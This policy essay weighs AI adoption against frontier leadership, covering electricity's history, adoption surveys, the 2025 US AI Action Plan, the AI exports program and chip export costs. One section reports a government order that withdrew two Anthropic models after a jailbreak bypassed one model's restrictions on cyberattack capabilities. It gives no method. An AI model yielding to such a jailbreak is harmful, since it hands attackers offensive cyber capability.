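The first industrial dynamos, which generate electricity, appeared in the 1870s. Factories then typically ran on one steam engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. Owners who only replaced the engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after factories gave each machine its own motor. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces this change from 1880 to 1930. Factories that made it got more output from the same labor and capital, which Devine considers more important than the energy they saved.

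The delay shows up in the statistics. For about three decades, American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5% a year faster.

Ding and Dafoe argue that military power follows the same pattern, because armed forces draw on civilian engineers, companies and infrastructure. Their main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. The Russian military pioneered electronic countermeasures in 1904, but Russia had no leading electrical companies and too few skilled workers. It imported essential parts such as high-voltage transformers, and when the First World War cut off those imports, Russian industry could not replace them. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, where Germany captured 100,000 men, German forces had access to detailed Russian marching orders, partly because the Russians lacked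 the equipment and knowledge to encrypt them.

Russia came much closer to matching Britain in submarines, which required a narrower set of skills. Ding and Dafoe take this as evidence that general economic weakness does not explain Russia's failure with electricity. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only one general-purpose technology and two countries.

Ding and Dafoe think that if AI followed electricity's timetable, starting from the research breakthroughs of the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not come until around the 2050s. Individual applications can arrive much sooner. The French used electric searchlights during the Prussian siege of Paris, long before electricity changed how whole navies fought. Cyberattacks may be a similar early military use of AI, and the best American models are already skilled at them.

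### Policies for spreading AI use

RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) recommends that the United States prepare for an "AI diffusion marathon" and calls for a national strategy to spread AI use. It argues that American national security circles are wrongly preparing for a sprint to AGI that one country will win within a few years. CSIS's *It’s Time for AI Policy to Get Serious* similarly criticizes Washington's "build-first" approach, drawing a comparison with the early car industry. European carmakers sold to the wealthy, while the United States took the lead by creating a mass market through assembly lines, higher wages and new roads.

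Concrete proposals for spreading AI mostly concern skills, small firms and regulation. In testimony to a Senate committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) recommended more support for community colleges that train people to work with AI, and for technology centers and field services that help small businesses adopt it. The OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* describes how advisers in such services help a firm define a business problem and build a small trial solution, while grants cover part of the risk. NSF's *AI Ready America Workshop Report* recommends funding more capacity in local networks that people already trust, because advertising campaigns and orders from above do not create trust.

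Schneider and Mittelsteadt focused on regulation in *The Key To Winning The Global AI Race*, proposing during the Biden administration that the government identify which existing laws apply to AI and which ones block useful products for little social benefit. They also pointed to a Food and Drug Administration proposal to approve the organizations that write medical software, so that each update would not need its own review.

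These measures need teachers, advisers and regulators, but few advanced chips. A frontier-first government could therefore adopt most of them without slowing its labs.

Schneider and Mittelsteadt also argued that the American lead was too fragile to build a strategy on. They expected open-source development and espionage to erode the lead in algorithms, and thought China was perhaps a year or two from making chips roughly competitive with Nvidia's. Three years later, Chinese companies were still renting American chips abroad, so at least the hardware lead has lasted longer than they expected.

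Ding limits the testimony's argument to economic growth and accepts that inventing first may rightly take priority where military power or control of supply chains is at stake. Many supporters of the frontier-first strategy worry about those things, so they could accept most of Ding's economic history without changing their minds.

Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, adds that countries should count the net benefits of AI, which are the gains minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. By that measure, a country that spreads AI quickly but handles failures badly could fall behind a slower but better prepared one.

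### Narayanan and Kapoor on institutions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity or the internet, which transformed society, rather than like a separate, superintelligent species. They expect use to lag decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

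In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a newer statement of their position, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think the speed of human and organizational change will limit how quickly society changes.

Kapoor and colleagues contrast this position with two others. *Technological determinists*, including many heads of AI companies, expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle to its use. People at the other extreme treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. In medicine, a determinist might predict that AI will soon cure nearly all diseases, and a skeptic might reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the skeptic that slow trials are an obstacle, but they look for ways to remove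 it, such as testing drugs in computer simulations or reforming the regulators.

On this view, someone who expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 can still expect hospitals, courts and factories to take decades to change. The economic benefits of a frontier lead would then be modest, and the case for prioritizing that lead would depend on uses that need few institutions to change, such as cyber operations or AI research.

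### Whether AI agents can shorten the delay

An AI agent may be able to help a firm reorganize and train its workers, which electric motors could not do. It can write the software that connects it to the firm's records, read the firm's manuals, operate the programs that employees already use and explain its work to them. If reorganizing and training caused the old delays, AI could spread much faster.

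ARI (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that economists expect AI's effects on work to be manageable partly because they rely on the standard theory of general-purpose technologies, which it considers inadequate for AI. It proposes a separate category, the "Dynamic General Purpose Technology". The label does not show that AI will spread faster, but AI companies' own experience provides some evidence that it will. Anthropic moved from handwritten code to agents in about three years, which was a major reorganization, but it is a software company full of AI specialists and did not need a regulator to approve each change.

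The effect elsewhere depends on which steps agents can speed up. Suppose a hospital needs two years to connect an AI system to its records, two more to reorganize its staff, and four to complete trials and get regulatory approval. If agents made the connecting and reorganizing ten times as fast, the total would fall from 8 years to 4.4. Trials and approval would then take up about 90% of the time, so speeding up the other steps further could save at most another 0.4 years. A regulator who halved the time for trials and approval would save two years.

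New companies could also shorten the delay, because a firm that starts out with AI agents has no old routines to change and can take customers from firms that adapt slowly. This works less well where the law protects existing providers. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers. The argument for faster adoption is therefore convincing for programming, marketing and other work that people already do on computers, but much weaker for hospitals, power grids and armies.

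### What the adoption surveys count

Surveys of American AI use in 2026 differ widely in their results because they count different things. The figures below come from Census Bureau data reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) and McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*.

| Survey | What it counts | Result |
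|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | US businesses that use AI | About 25%, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | US employees who use AI at work | 53% at least a few times a year, 16% daily |
| McKinsey | Companies that report any effect of AI on operating profit | 37%, no higher than before |

The first two results are compatible because the Census figure gives a shop with three employees the same weight as a company with 100,000, and large companies employ a large share of workers. Some employees also use AI on their own initiative. Gallup's 53% includes people who have tried a chatbot only a few times a year, so the 16% figure for daily use is a better measure of how much work has changed. The high rate in computing and publishing fits the view that AI spreads fastest where the work is already digital.

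Comparisons between countries are less reliable. In testimony, Ding divided the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index into measures of a country's ability to invent and measures of its ability to spread inventions. China's average world rank was 13.8 for inventing and 47.2 for spreading, compared with 11.9 and 26.9 for the United States. Ding called this China's "diffusion deficit". In 2018, more than 85% of US firms used cloud computing, over twice the Chinese rate.

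The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* (2026) comes close to the opposite conclusion, suggesting that China may already be years ahead in deploying AI and citing its use in factories, ports, power grids and hospitals. Ding's figures cannot refute this because they are old and mostly measure earlier technologies. But Ding had already noted that China could deploy a few technologies on a huge scale, such as mobile payments and high-speed rail, while ordinary businesses were slow to adopt digital tools. The use of AI in Chinese ports does not show how many small Chinese firms use it. A fair comparison would count the same kind of use, at the same frequency, in China and the United States.

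### Why frequent use may not raise profits

Many people can use AI at work without much effect on their employers' profits. Brookings' *AI growth acceleration versus distributional fairness* partly attributes this to the *productivity J-curve*. When a general-purpose technology arrives, firms spend money and staff time on software, training and new procedures before these produce anything to sell. Measured productivity can therefore dip before it rises. The OECD adds that firms tend to underestimate how much they will have to change, so the dip may last longer than managers expect.

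Saving time also doesn't always raise profit. If AI saves each of a firm's 100 employees 5% of their working time, the firm gains the work of five people. Its profit rises only if it sells the additional work or spends less on wages. Employees might instead use the time to improve reports that were already good enough. If competitors have the same AI and cut their prices, customers get the benefit. The country is then better off even though no firm earns more, so McKinsey's figure is a poor measure of the national gain.

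Revisions to official data also make productivity trends hard to read. With its January 2026 release, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its March 2025 job count by nearly 900,000. Productivity is output divided by labor, so a revision of that size can change the apparent trend. The J-curve predicts flat profits and productivity in 2026, but a technology with few benefits would produce the same result. A government would need several more years of data to tell the two apart.

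### How long an early adopter stays ahead

Suppose full adoption of AI raises a country's output by 20%, and adoption takes 20 years at a steady pace. A second country follows the same path five years later. The early adopter gains one percentage point a year, so after five years it is five points ahead. It keeps that lead until year 20, then loses it over the next five years as the second country finishes. In total, the early adopter gains extra output worth 20% × 5 years, or one full year of its original output.

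If AI agents shortened adoption from 20 years to four but the second country still started five years late, the first country's total advantage would be the same. If agents also let the second country start only one year late, the advantage would fall to a fifth of a year's output. Faster adoption makes everyone richer sooner, but it can make a head start less valuable because latecomers can use the same agents to catch up.

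The example assumes that the benefits stop at 20%. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether that assumption fits generative AI. They compare the technology to a light bulb, a dynamo and a microscope. The light bulb raised output per hour permanently, but growth returned to normal once everyone had one. The dynamo led to a long series of further inventions, and the microscope improved research itself. If AI resembles the light bulb, late adopters eventually catch up. If it resembles the other two, early adopters may develop new products and methods that latecomers lack at first, though latecomers can copy many of these too.

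In *Who'll win AI race?*, Sweet (2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman expects being first to matter only in some areas. Some historical evidence suggests that using inventions well can matter more than making them. Ding cites an estimate that 93% of productivity gains in high-income countries came from knowledge that originated abroad.

### Switching costs at each layer of the AI stack

Foreign customers give a country a lasting advantage only if they stay. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* describes the contest as a platform race, in which countries compete to have developers and businesses build on their systems. It says benchmark leads change monthly and bring no durable advantage. That is roughly true of individual companies, but American models as a group have usually stayed months ahead of Chinese ones. Its stronger argument is that customers can replace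 some layers of the AI stack much more easily than others.

| Layer | What a customer has to do to switch | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Send requests to another model, test the results and adjust the instructions | Low for simple tasks, higher for agents that work with many internal systems |
| Application | Move records and retrain employees | Medium |
| Cloud service | Move data, rebuild security settings and wait for contracts to end | High |
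| Chips | Buy new hardware and adapt software written for the old chips, such as programs that use Nvidia's CUDA tools | High for companies that own chips, low for customers who only rent a finished service |

A customer deciding whether to switch providers can divide the one-time cost of switching by the yearly saving to see how long it would take to recover the money. Suppose a firm spends $1 million a year on a model, and a rival offers the same quality for 40% less. If testing and adjustment cost $100,000, the firm recovers the money in three months. Suppose the firm also spends $1 million a year on cloud services, and a competitor charges 10% less but moving would cost $500,000. Recovering that would take five years, so most managers would not switch.

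Anthropic grew more slowly while competitors' models were stronger, which fits the view that customers switch models easily. But model companies are trying to make switching harder. An agent that has permission to use a firm's systems, remembers past work and has passed the firm's security checks is harder to replace than a chatbot.

Better AI could also make it easier to switch cloud providers or chip makers. Much of the cost of switching is programming, which agents do well. If they learn to reliably rewrite software written for Nvidia chips to run on other chips, one of the industry's strongest forms of lock-in could weaken within a few years. Data laws, long contracts and the price of new hardware would still make switching harder.

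### When foreign use brings influence

Foreign sales bring revenue as soon as customers pay, but they bring political influence only if the supplier can withhold something the customer cannot replace in time and the supplier's government can control whether it does so. These conditions all held when Russia went without transformers in the First World War.

Closed models usually fail the second condition, because a customer who loses access to one can often move to a slightly weaker model within weeks. Open-weight models fail the first, since nobody can recall them. The popularity of China's open models therefore gives it less coercive power than their market share suggests. China may still gain influence over what people read. Baidu's chatbot filtered sensitive content well enough to satisfy Chinese regulators, according to Schneider and Mittelsteadt, and a model with similar filters could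 be used abroad, although users of an open-weight model can try to remove the filters.

Cloud services meet the conditions best, because the supplier can close an account at any time and moving to another supplier takes months. A chip seller cannot switch off chips it has already delivered unless it can control them remotely, but it can refuse to supply spare parts and next-generation chips. This influence also weakens with use, because a government that cuts off one customer gives all the others a reason to find a second supplier.

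If models become commodities and platforms do not, a country's share of model use is a poor measure of success. Foreign firms that use an American model through a local data center could leave within a month. They would be much more likely to stay if they kept their data and security systems with an American cloud company, even if they ran Chinese models there. A government that puts adoption first would then do better to promote cloud services and developer tools than any particular model.

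A frontier lead would still be useful in that world, because customers who want the best model may sign a cloud contract to get it. For a country with strong cloud companies, a lead of several months could bring in customers who stay for years. This works only if labs release their best models instead of keeping them for internal research, and if those models are easier to get on that country's clouds than elsewhere.

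Platforms might become commodities too, if AI agents make it easy to switch between them. Foreign market share would then bring revenue but little influence, and most of the lasting benefit of adoption would come from use at home. Training programs and advice for small firms would still be valuable, because a firm that learns to use AI well keeps most of that skill when it changes suppliers.

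## The 2025 US AI Action Plan, which pursues both aims

On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration published its national strategy, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. The first part opens by stating that America must have "the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in the "creative and transformative application of these systems", according to the text archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025). The plan lists dozens of actions for federal agencies under the headings of innovation, infrastructure and international diplomacy, but it never ranks the two aims.

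### Measures for the frontier, for adoption and for both

| Aim | Main measures in the plan |
|---|---|
| Frontier | Research into new approaches to AI, intelligence on foreign frontier projects, protection of AI companies against hackers and insiders, stricter chip controls |
| Adoption | Centers where firms can test AI tools with regulators' backing, worker training, AI tools for federal employees, support for open-weight models, exports of the full AI stack |
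| Both | Faster permits for data centers, chip factories and power plants, a stronger electric grid, research on making AI more predictable, security tests of frontier models |

Data centers are in the last row because the same building can train a model or serve customers. The administration presents them mainly as a way to win and describes the growth of China's power grid as a threat to "America's path to AI dominance".

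The chip measures mostly enforce or extend existing controls. One is to explore features that verify a chip's location, so officials can tell whether it has reached a prohibited country. Another would cover components of chipmaking machines, since existing controls apply to the major machines but not to many of their parts. The administration also wants allies to adopt matching controls and not sell China products that American firms are barred from selling there. If allies refuse, it suggests using tariffs, or rules that extend American controls to goods made abroad, which could penalize countries it also hopes to win as customers.

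The plan's view of adoption is close to Ding's and Kapoor's. It describes the bottleneck as the "limited and slow adoption of AI", particularly in large, established organizations, and not necessarily a shortage of models or applications. It singles out health care, where people distrust or don't understand the technology, the rules are complicated and standards are unclear. Its proposals include measuring how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks, and giving frontier language models to every federal employee whose work could benefit. Intelligence and defense officials would also regularly compare how widely American and rival security agencies use AI.

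The administration does not conclude from slow adoption that a longer lead at the frontier would add little to growth. Even if it would, the lead could still matter for military reasons.

The plan supports open-weight models because startups can adapt them freely, and because firms and agencies with sensitive data can run them without sending it to a supplier. It also says such models could become global standards in some areas of business and research. But Chinese laboratories can download them too, and elsewhere in the plan the administration wants to stop adversaries from "free-riding on our innovation and investment". The plan lets each developer choose between open and closed release. The best defense of this position is probably that foreign developers who want open models will otherwise build on Chinese ones.

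The plan calls for exporting the full AI stack to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It doesn't list members or set out how to join, although deals must meet American security requirements. It warns that countries will turn to America's rivals if the United States doesn't meet their demand.

Most of these measures can coexist, because training workers or approving a power line takes nothing from a frontier laboratory. The two aims are harder to reconcile when compute is scarce. The plan makes clear who comes first only in a national emergency, for which the Pentagon should arrange priority access to commercial computing. It has no rule for choosing between an American laboratory and a foreign customer who want the same chips. Its only guidance on sharing advanced technology is that the government should "appropriately balance" this with national security.

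### The forecasts missing from the plan

The plan gives no date for powerful AI and no estimate of takeoff speed. Its three parts never mention AGI, superintelligence or AI taking over AI research. The closest it comes to a timeline is a warning that the most powerful systems may pose new security risks "in the near future", such as by helping people carry out cyberattacks or make weapons.

The plan predicts that foreign adversaries will likely soon have models with the same risks as American frontier models. Evaluators have since measured lags of several months, which fits this prediction. The prediction implies that a frontier lead is brief, and the plan gives no reason to expect the lead to grow.

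Some measures make sense only if there is plenty of time. The plan would introduce middle school students to jobs in AI infrastructure, but a 12-year-old who joined such a program in 2026 would not start work until the 2030s. New chip factories also take years to build. The administration compares AI to past general-purpose technologies, at least in its need for new infrastructure. It is more cautious about jobs and asks the Department of Labor to plan for a range of possible effects.

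Together, these measures fit a future in which AI improves steadily, the United States stays some months ahead, and organizations need years to change. They also fit a late but fast takeoff reasonably well, especially since intelligence on foreign projects might give some warning.

They fit an early, fast takeoff much less well. The plan sets no threshold at which American laboratories would get chips ahead of foreign buyers, and it has no policy for models that companies use internally but don't release. An administration can add such rules later, but until it does, officials have to settle conflicts between the aims case by case, and quickly.

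### From Executive Order 14320 to a menu of 33 packages

Trump signed Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack", on the day the plan came out. According to the law firm Baker Botts, the order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up an export program. Commerce announced the program on the ninetieth day, but the rest took much longer.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
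| July 23, 2025 | Trump signs the order |
| October 21, 2025 | Commerce launches the American AI Exports Program |
| November 17, 2025 | Commerce extends the period for comments on the program |
| April 1 to June 30, 2026 | Groups of companies apply |
| July 6, 2026 | Commerce reports 78 applications |
| November 16, 2026 | Commerce designates the first 33 packages |
| November 30, 2026 | Applications open for single deals |

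The International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* gives the October and November 2025 dates, and the agency's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) gives the number of applications. The November 2026 steps come from *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export ‘Super Intelligence’* (Stan, 2026). By March 2026, Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) was describing the rollout as delayed and "sometimes marred by confusion".

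Commerce had planned to check each application for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that. On that schedule, a complete application filed on the last day should have had an answer by about September 19, two months before the first designations. The list of packages came almost 16 months after the order, which is longer than the time left before a Superhuman AI Researcher on the AI Futures Project's forecast.

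By November, the Commerce Department had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, with "SI" short for "Super Intelligence". The name does not imply a forecast, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) uses "SI" for chips that companies can already buy, and the program's packages include ordinary business software.

Under Commerce's call for proposals (Federal Register, 2026), a group of companies, or *consortium*, must offer products or services for every layer of the AI stack. It needs an American company as its lead member but does not need a buyer to apply. No member or subcontractor may come from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.

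At least 51% of the hardware's value should come from manufacturing in the United States. This could be difficult because factories in Taiwan make most advanced AI chips, but Commerce can approve a package that is below 51%. An American company may build a package around a foreign open-weight model as long as the model's developer is not from a country of concern.

Commerce also made a concession to governments that want AI of their own. In exceptional cases, a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" can supply the models or the largest share of the hardware layer, but only in packages for its home country. A government could buy American chips and security software but use a domestic model. This would bring the United States less revenue and influence than selling the full package, but more than losing the contract.

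### What designation gives a company

American officials show foreign buyers a list of designated packages, and buyers can order the whole stack or particular layers. Commerce then provides one or more of the benefits below if officials judge this to be in the national interest.

| Benefit | Limit |
|---|---|
| Introductions to foreign governments and support in seeking contracts | No promise of support in any particular case, and Commerce may also help a competitor |
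| Presentation at program events | No guarantee that a buyer will choose the package |
| Priority review of export licenses | No guarantee of approval |
| Priority referral to federal lenders and insurers | Each agency still applies its own lending standards |

The program's website, run by the U.S. Department of Commerce, makes the financing sound more certain than the call does. It advertises "priority access to federal financing", but the call offers only priority in passing requests to the agencies that decide. A designated company might therefore get a faster decision but still be refused.

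The business software company Salesforce is in one of the 33 consortia. Stan reports that its package runs AI agents on Salesforce's own models and those of other companies, using its American-based cloud service. A package like this can spread American AI without including the most capable model available.

There is little public evidence of sales. The official figures count applications and designations, and Stan's account of the 33 packages mentions no signed contracts. The first project that officials marketed as part of the program was a data center in South Korea, and they did so months before any package was designated. A week after the designations, the U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorize exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips to Qatar, but its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) does not connect that deal to the program. Three weeks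 after the first designations is too early to expect many contracts, so the lack of reported sales is not yet much evidence about whether the program will work.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, while companies were still preparing their applications, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. These were Anthropic's most advanced models, and the applicants might have wanted to sell them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it saw no other way to comply. Older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

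The government did not publish the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Officials told Anthropic that they had learned of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting around a model's safety restrictions. Fable 5's restrictions were meant to keep users from accessing the cyberattack capabilities of Mythos 5, the model it is built on. Politico reported that the evidence came from Amazon and that officials considered it proof of a security problem, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort" after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

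Anthropic replied that the jailbreak worked in only one specific case, and that the same method elicited similar abilities from other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It argued that applying this standard to every company would essentially stop new releases. David Sacks defended the government and said the problem "should be easily resolved".

Commerce ended the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

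Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, saw the order as a rejection of its own export policy. He told Axios that the strategy behind the program "is no longer relevant to decision makers in the U.S. government" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). On X, he pointed out that the administration was willing to sell advanced chips to China while keeping Britain from using America's best models. Brookings also argued that the order undercut the Action Plan's goal of spreading American AI.

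The wider industry worried about reliability. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) noted that Anthropic and OpenAI owe much of their value to the expectation that people worldwide will use their best models. DW described allies' alarm at an American "kill switch".

Access was off for about 18 days, or 5% of a year. As a rough estimate, suppose a foreign firm loses the model's usual benefit on each of those days, plus the same amount again from disruption. A firm that expects one such interruption a year would then lose about 10% of the model's annual value, so it should prefer a reliable rival that is up to 10% less useful. If it expects an interruption only once in five years, the expected loss drops to about 2% a year. Firms that could switch to Opus 4.8 for a few weeks probably lost less, while a hospital or bank that had to get a new model approved first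 could lose more.

The security concern was plausible, since government tests have found that the best American models can exploit many software flaws. The order was much harder to defend, because nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a model, and if the jailbreak did work on GPT-5.5, attackers could have used that model instead. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global (2026)). A week after the order, Trump said that Anthropic was not a security threat and had "behaved very responsibly", according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026).

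The episode is also an imperfect example of putting the frontier ahead of adoption. The order resembled a frontier-first policy in keeping the model from foreigners, but it also kept the model from Americans and locked some of Anthropic's own staff out of their best tools. Some observers saw the order as punishment, because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Ball could not tell whether the motive was hostility to Anthropic or an extreme view of national security.

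Foreign buyers learned that the US government can remove a closed American model within hours. The Action Plan had called for agencies to test frontier models for security risks, but it included no procedure for withdrawing a model already in use worldwide. Buyers who worry about a repeat can ask for a package with an open-weight model running on local hardware, which the export program allows. That would protect them from a sudden withdrawal, but the United States would lose the ability to recall a dangerous model.

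### Whether the program creates new exports

Winter-Levy, who wrote the Carnegie study of export strategies, and Tawil criticized the program in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Just Security, 2026), published the day before the Anthropic order. They support the program's purpose but think it may mostly count deals that companies would have made anyway. Their test is *additionality*, meaning whether government support changes what happens. If designated companies sign ten contracts worth $1 billion each but would have signed eight without help, officials can advertise $10 billion in exports when the program caused only $2 billion.

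Their main example is South Korea, a close ally with an advanced technology industry and existing American suppliers, so a data center there probably needed little help from the US government. They would focus on large "swing states" that might otherwise commit to Chinese systems. Commerce named no priority countries, and its call explains the four factors for judging applications in fewer than 70 words.

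The criticism is slightly too harsh on one point, because the call includes something close to an additionality test. Under the call, an application will generally be stronger if American involvement could change a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But this is only a preference, and Commerce may approve packages for any foreign market. A consortium also does not have to identify a buyer, so officials often cannot know which contract their help would change.

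The government argues that American companies need organized support because China already provides it. William Kimmitt, the Commerce official in charge of the program, said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies" (International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026)). CNAS's *Recommendations for Promoting American AI Abroad* (2025) gives this some support, reporting that Alibaba and Huawei sell "AI in a box", which combines chips, cloud services and trained models for buyers with less technical experience. A ministry that cannot assemble such a system itself may choose a supplier that sells it complete, even if the American parts are better. Winter-Levy and Tawil accept that a full package could help these buyers.

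Faster licensing could also be valuable for a deal that would have happened anyway, because a foreign customer who gets American chips six months sooner has less time to consider a Chinese offer. A designation requires little from the government, mainly the attention of diplomats and licensing officers, but that becomes a problem as the number of packages grows. Commerce set no limit on that number, and if most large American exporters have priority, it helps none of them much.

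Governments that want control over their own AI are a harder problem. France hosted its national health data on Microsoft's cloud, faced years of controversy over possible American access, and then moved to a French supplier. Winter-Levy and Tawil fear that packages promoted by Washington will strengthen such objections. The National Champion rule addresses part of this concern, but only in exceptional cases. The Anthropic order gave the objectors a much stronger argument.

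Winter-Levy and Tawil acknowledge risks in their approach. Deals that need government help are also the most likely to fail commercially, and countries where China is a serious competitor are the most inclined to buy from both China and the United States. Officials running a program that backed only such deals would have more failures to explain to Congress than if the program backed data centers in South Korea.

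The single-deal applications that opened on November 30 should make it easier to judge whether a deal would happen without the program. Companies can apply with only the layers a particular customer wants, so smaller firms no longer need partners for the whole stack, and officials can ask what is blocking the sale. If the obstacle is a slow license or a lack of political assurances, the US government may be the only one able to remove it. A deal probably does not need the program if the company cannot name an obstacle.

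## What exporting AI chips to allies costs the exporter

A chip deal can meet every condition of the American export program and still slow American labs. The *opportunity cost* of exporting AI chips is the frontier work that domestic labs forgo because the chips go abroad. This cost can be much smaller than you would expect from the number of chips exported, because American companies use many of the American chips in other countries, and chips kept at home are useless without electricity.

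### Location, ownership, use and control

A chip in Abu Dhabi can belong to an American cloud company, do work for a bank in Madrid and depend on an Emirati power supply. Its location determines which government could seize it. Its owner decides what to do with it when a better use comes along, and its user benefits from the computing. The cloud company may be able to cut off the bank's use by closing its account, and the host country may be able to do so by turning off the electricity.

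*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025), a CSET analysis, distinguishes these roles in four deals with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia. The UAE government effectively controls the AI company G42, and Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain. The table shows the arrangements as of October 2025.

| Deal | Who owns the buildings | Who runs the cloud or AI service | Oversight beyond ordinary export controls |
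|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, UAE | G42 | Microsoft | Binding agreement between the companies, with input from both governments |
| Stargate UAE | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle and other US firms (expected) | US–UAE framework, with security details unsettled |
| Amazon and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Not disclosed | Amazon | None announced |
| Nvidia and Humain, Saudi Arabia | Humain | Humain | None announced |

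Microsoft could shut down its own service inside G42's buildings, but Humain runs the Nvidia chips itself. The US government's main threat against Humain would be to refuse the next shipment.

### A formula for the lost compute

The opportunity cost can be estimated by multiplying three numbers:

compute lost = chips exported × share that domestic labs would otherwise have used × share of those that they cannot use abroad

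Under a preliminary agreement, Chavez reports, the UAE could import up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, with 100,000 for G42 and 400,000 for American firms operating there. Suppose that American labs would otherwise have used 40% of the chips, and that they can use all of the American firms' chips but none of G42's 20%. American labs would then lose 500,000 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 40,000 chips a year, or about 2% of OpenAI's compute, which one estimate puts at the equivalent of 1.8 million chips.

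If G42 controlled all 500,000 chips and gave American labs no access, the loss would be 200,000 chips, five times as many. The 40% is an assumption, and the 20% is probably too low, because Microsoft and Oracle also rent chips to customers who do no frontier research.

### Why short timelines make each chip more valuable

Labs use chips over time, so the loss is easier to judge in *chip-months* (one chip working for one month). Doing without 40,000 chips for a year means losing 480,000 chip-months. A lab with 1.8 million chips has 21.6 million chip-months in a year. If AI will take over research in one year, the loss is 2.2% of the compute the lab can use before then. If that will take ten years, the loss is about 0.2%, even if the lab never buys another chip. With long timelines, the lab can also make up for the loss when new factories open.

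But chips usually don't ship when a deal is signed, because they are of no use until the data center is ready. If construction takes 22 months, a project begun in December 2026 will need its chips around October 2028, which is after the AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher. Someone who accepts that forecast should worry much less about chips for new data centers than about shipments to finished ones.

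### Whether chips or electricity are scarce

Domestic labs lose compute only if they could have run the exported chips at home. Suppose they had enough electricity for only 50,000 of the 500,000 chips. The share they would otherwise have used falls to 10%, and the formula gives a loss of 10,000 chips. But American firms would have 400,000 chips running in the UAE, a gain the formula leaves out. Exports can therefore increase the compute available to American labs when electricity is the bottleneck.

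Chips seem to have been scarcer than electricity for most of 2026. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) found in May that electricity had been the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025, but chip production had since become the tighter one. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the bottleneck "goes back and forth" and was chips again. The main limit was the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes about 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

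In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) estimated in March that TSMC would be unable to meet demand fully for two years. AI was set to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, with phones and computers getting most of the rest. Moving a quarter of the phone makers' 2026 share to AI could yield about 700,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, if enough memory and packaging were available. Some chips for export could therefore be made with capacity taken from phone makers instead of from AI labs. But memory is also short. SK Hynix, the leading maker of the memory that AI chips need, had reportedly sold out its 2026 production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*.

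There is also direct evidence that exports compete with American labs for chip supply. When sales of the H200 to China stalled in March 2026, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to its next generation of chips, for which OpenAI, Google and other American firms had confirmed orders. CNAS concludes that each chip sold to China leaves one fewer for American companies and their allies, but still recommends "aggressively exporting" chips to allies. Under the formula, these positions can both be right, because American labs can use almost none of the chips in China but many of those in an allied country where American companies run the data centers.

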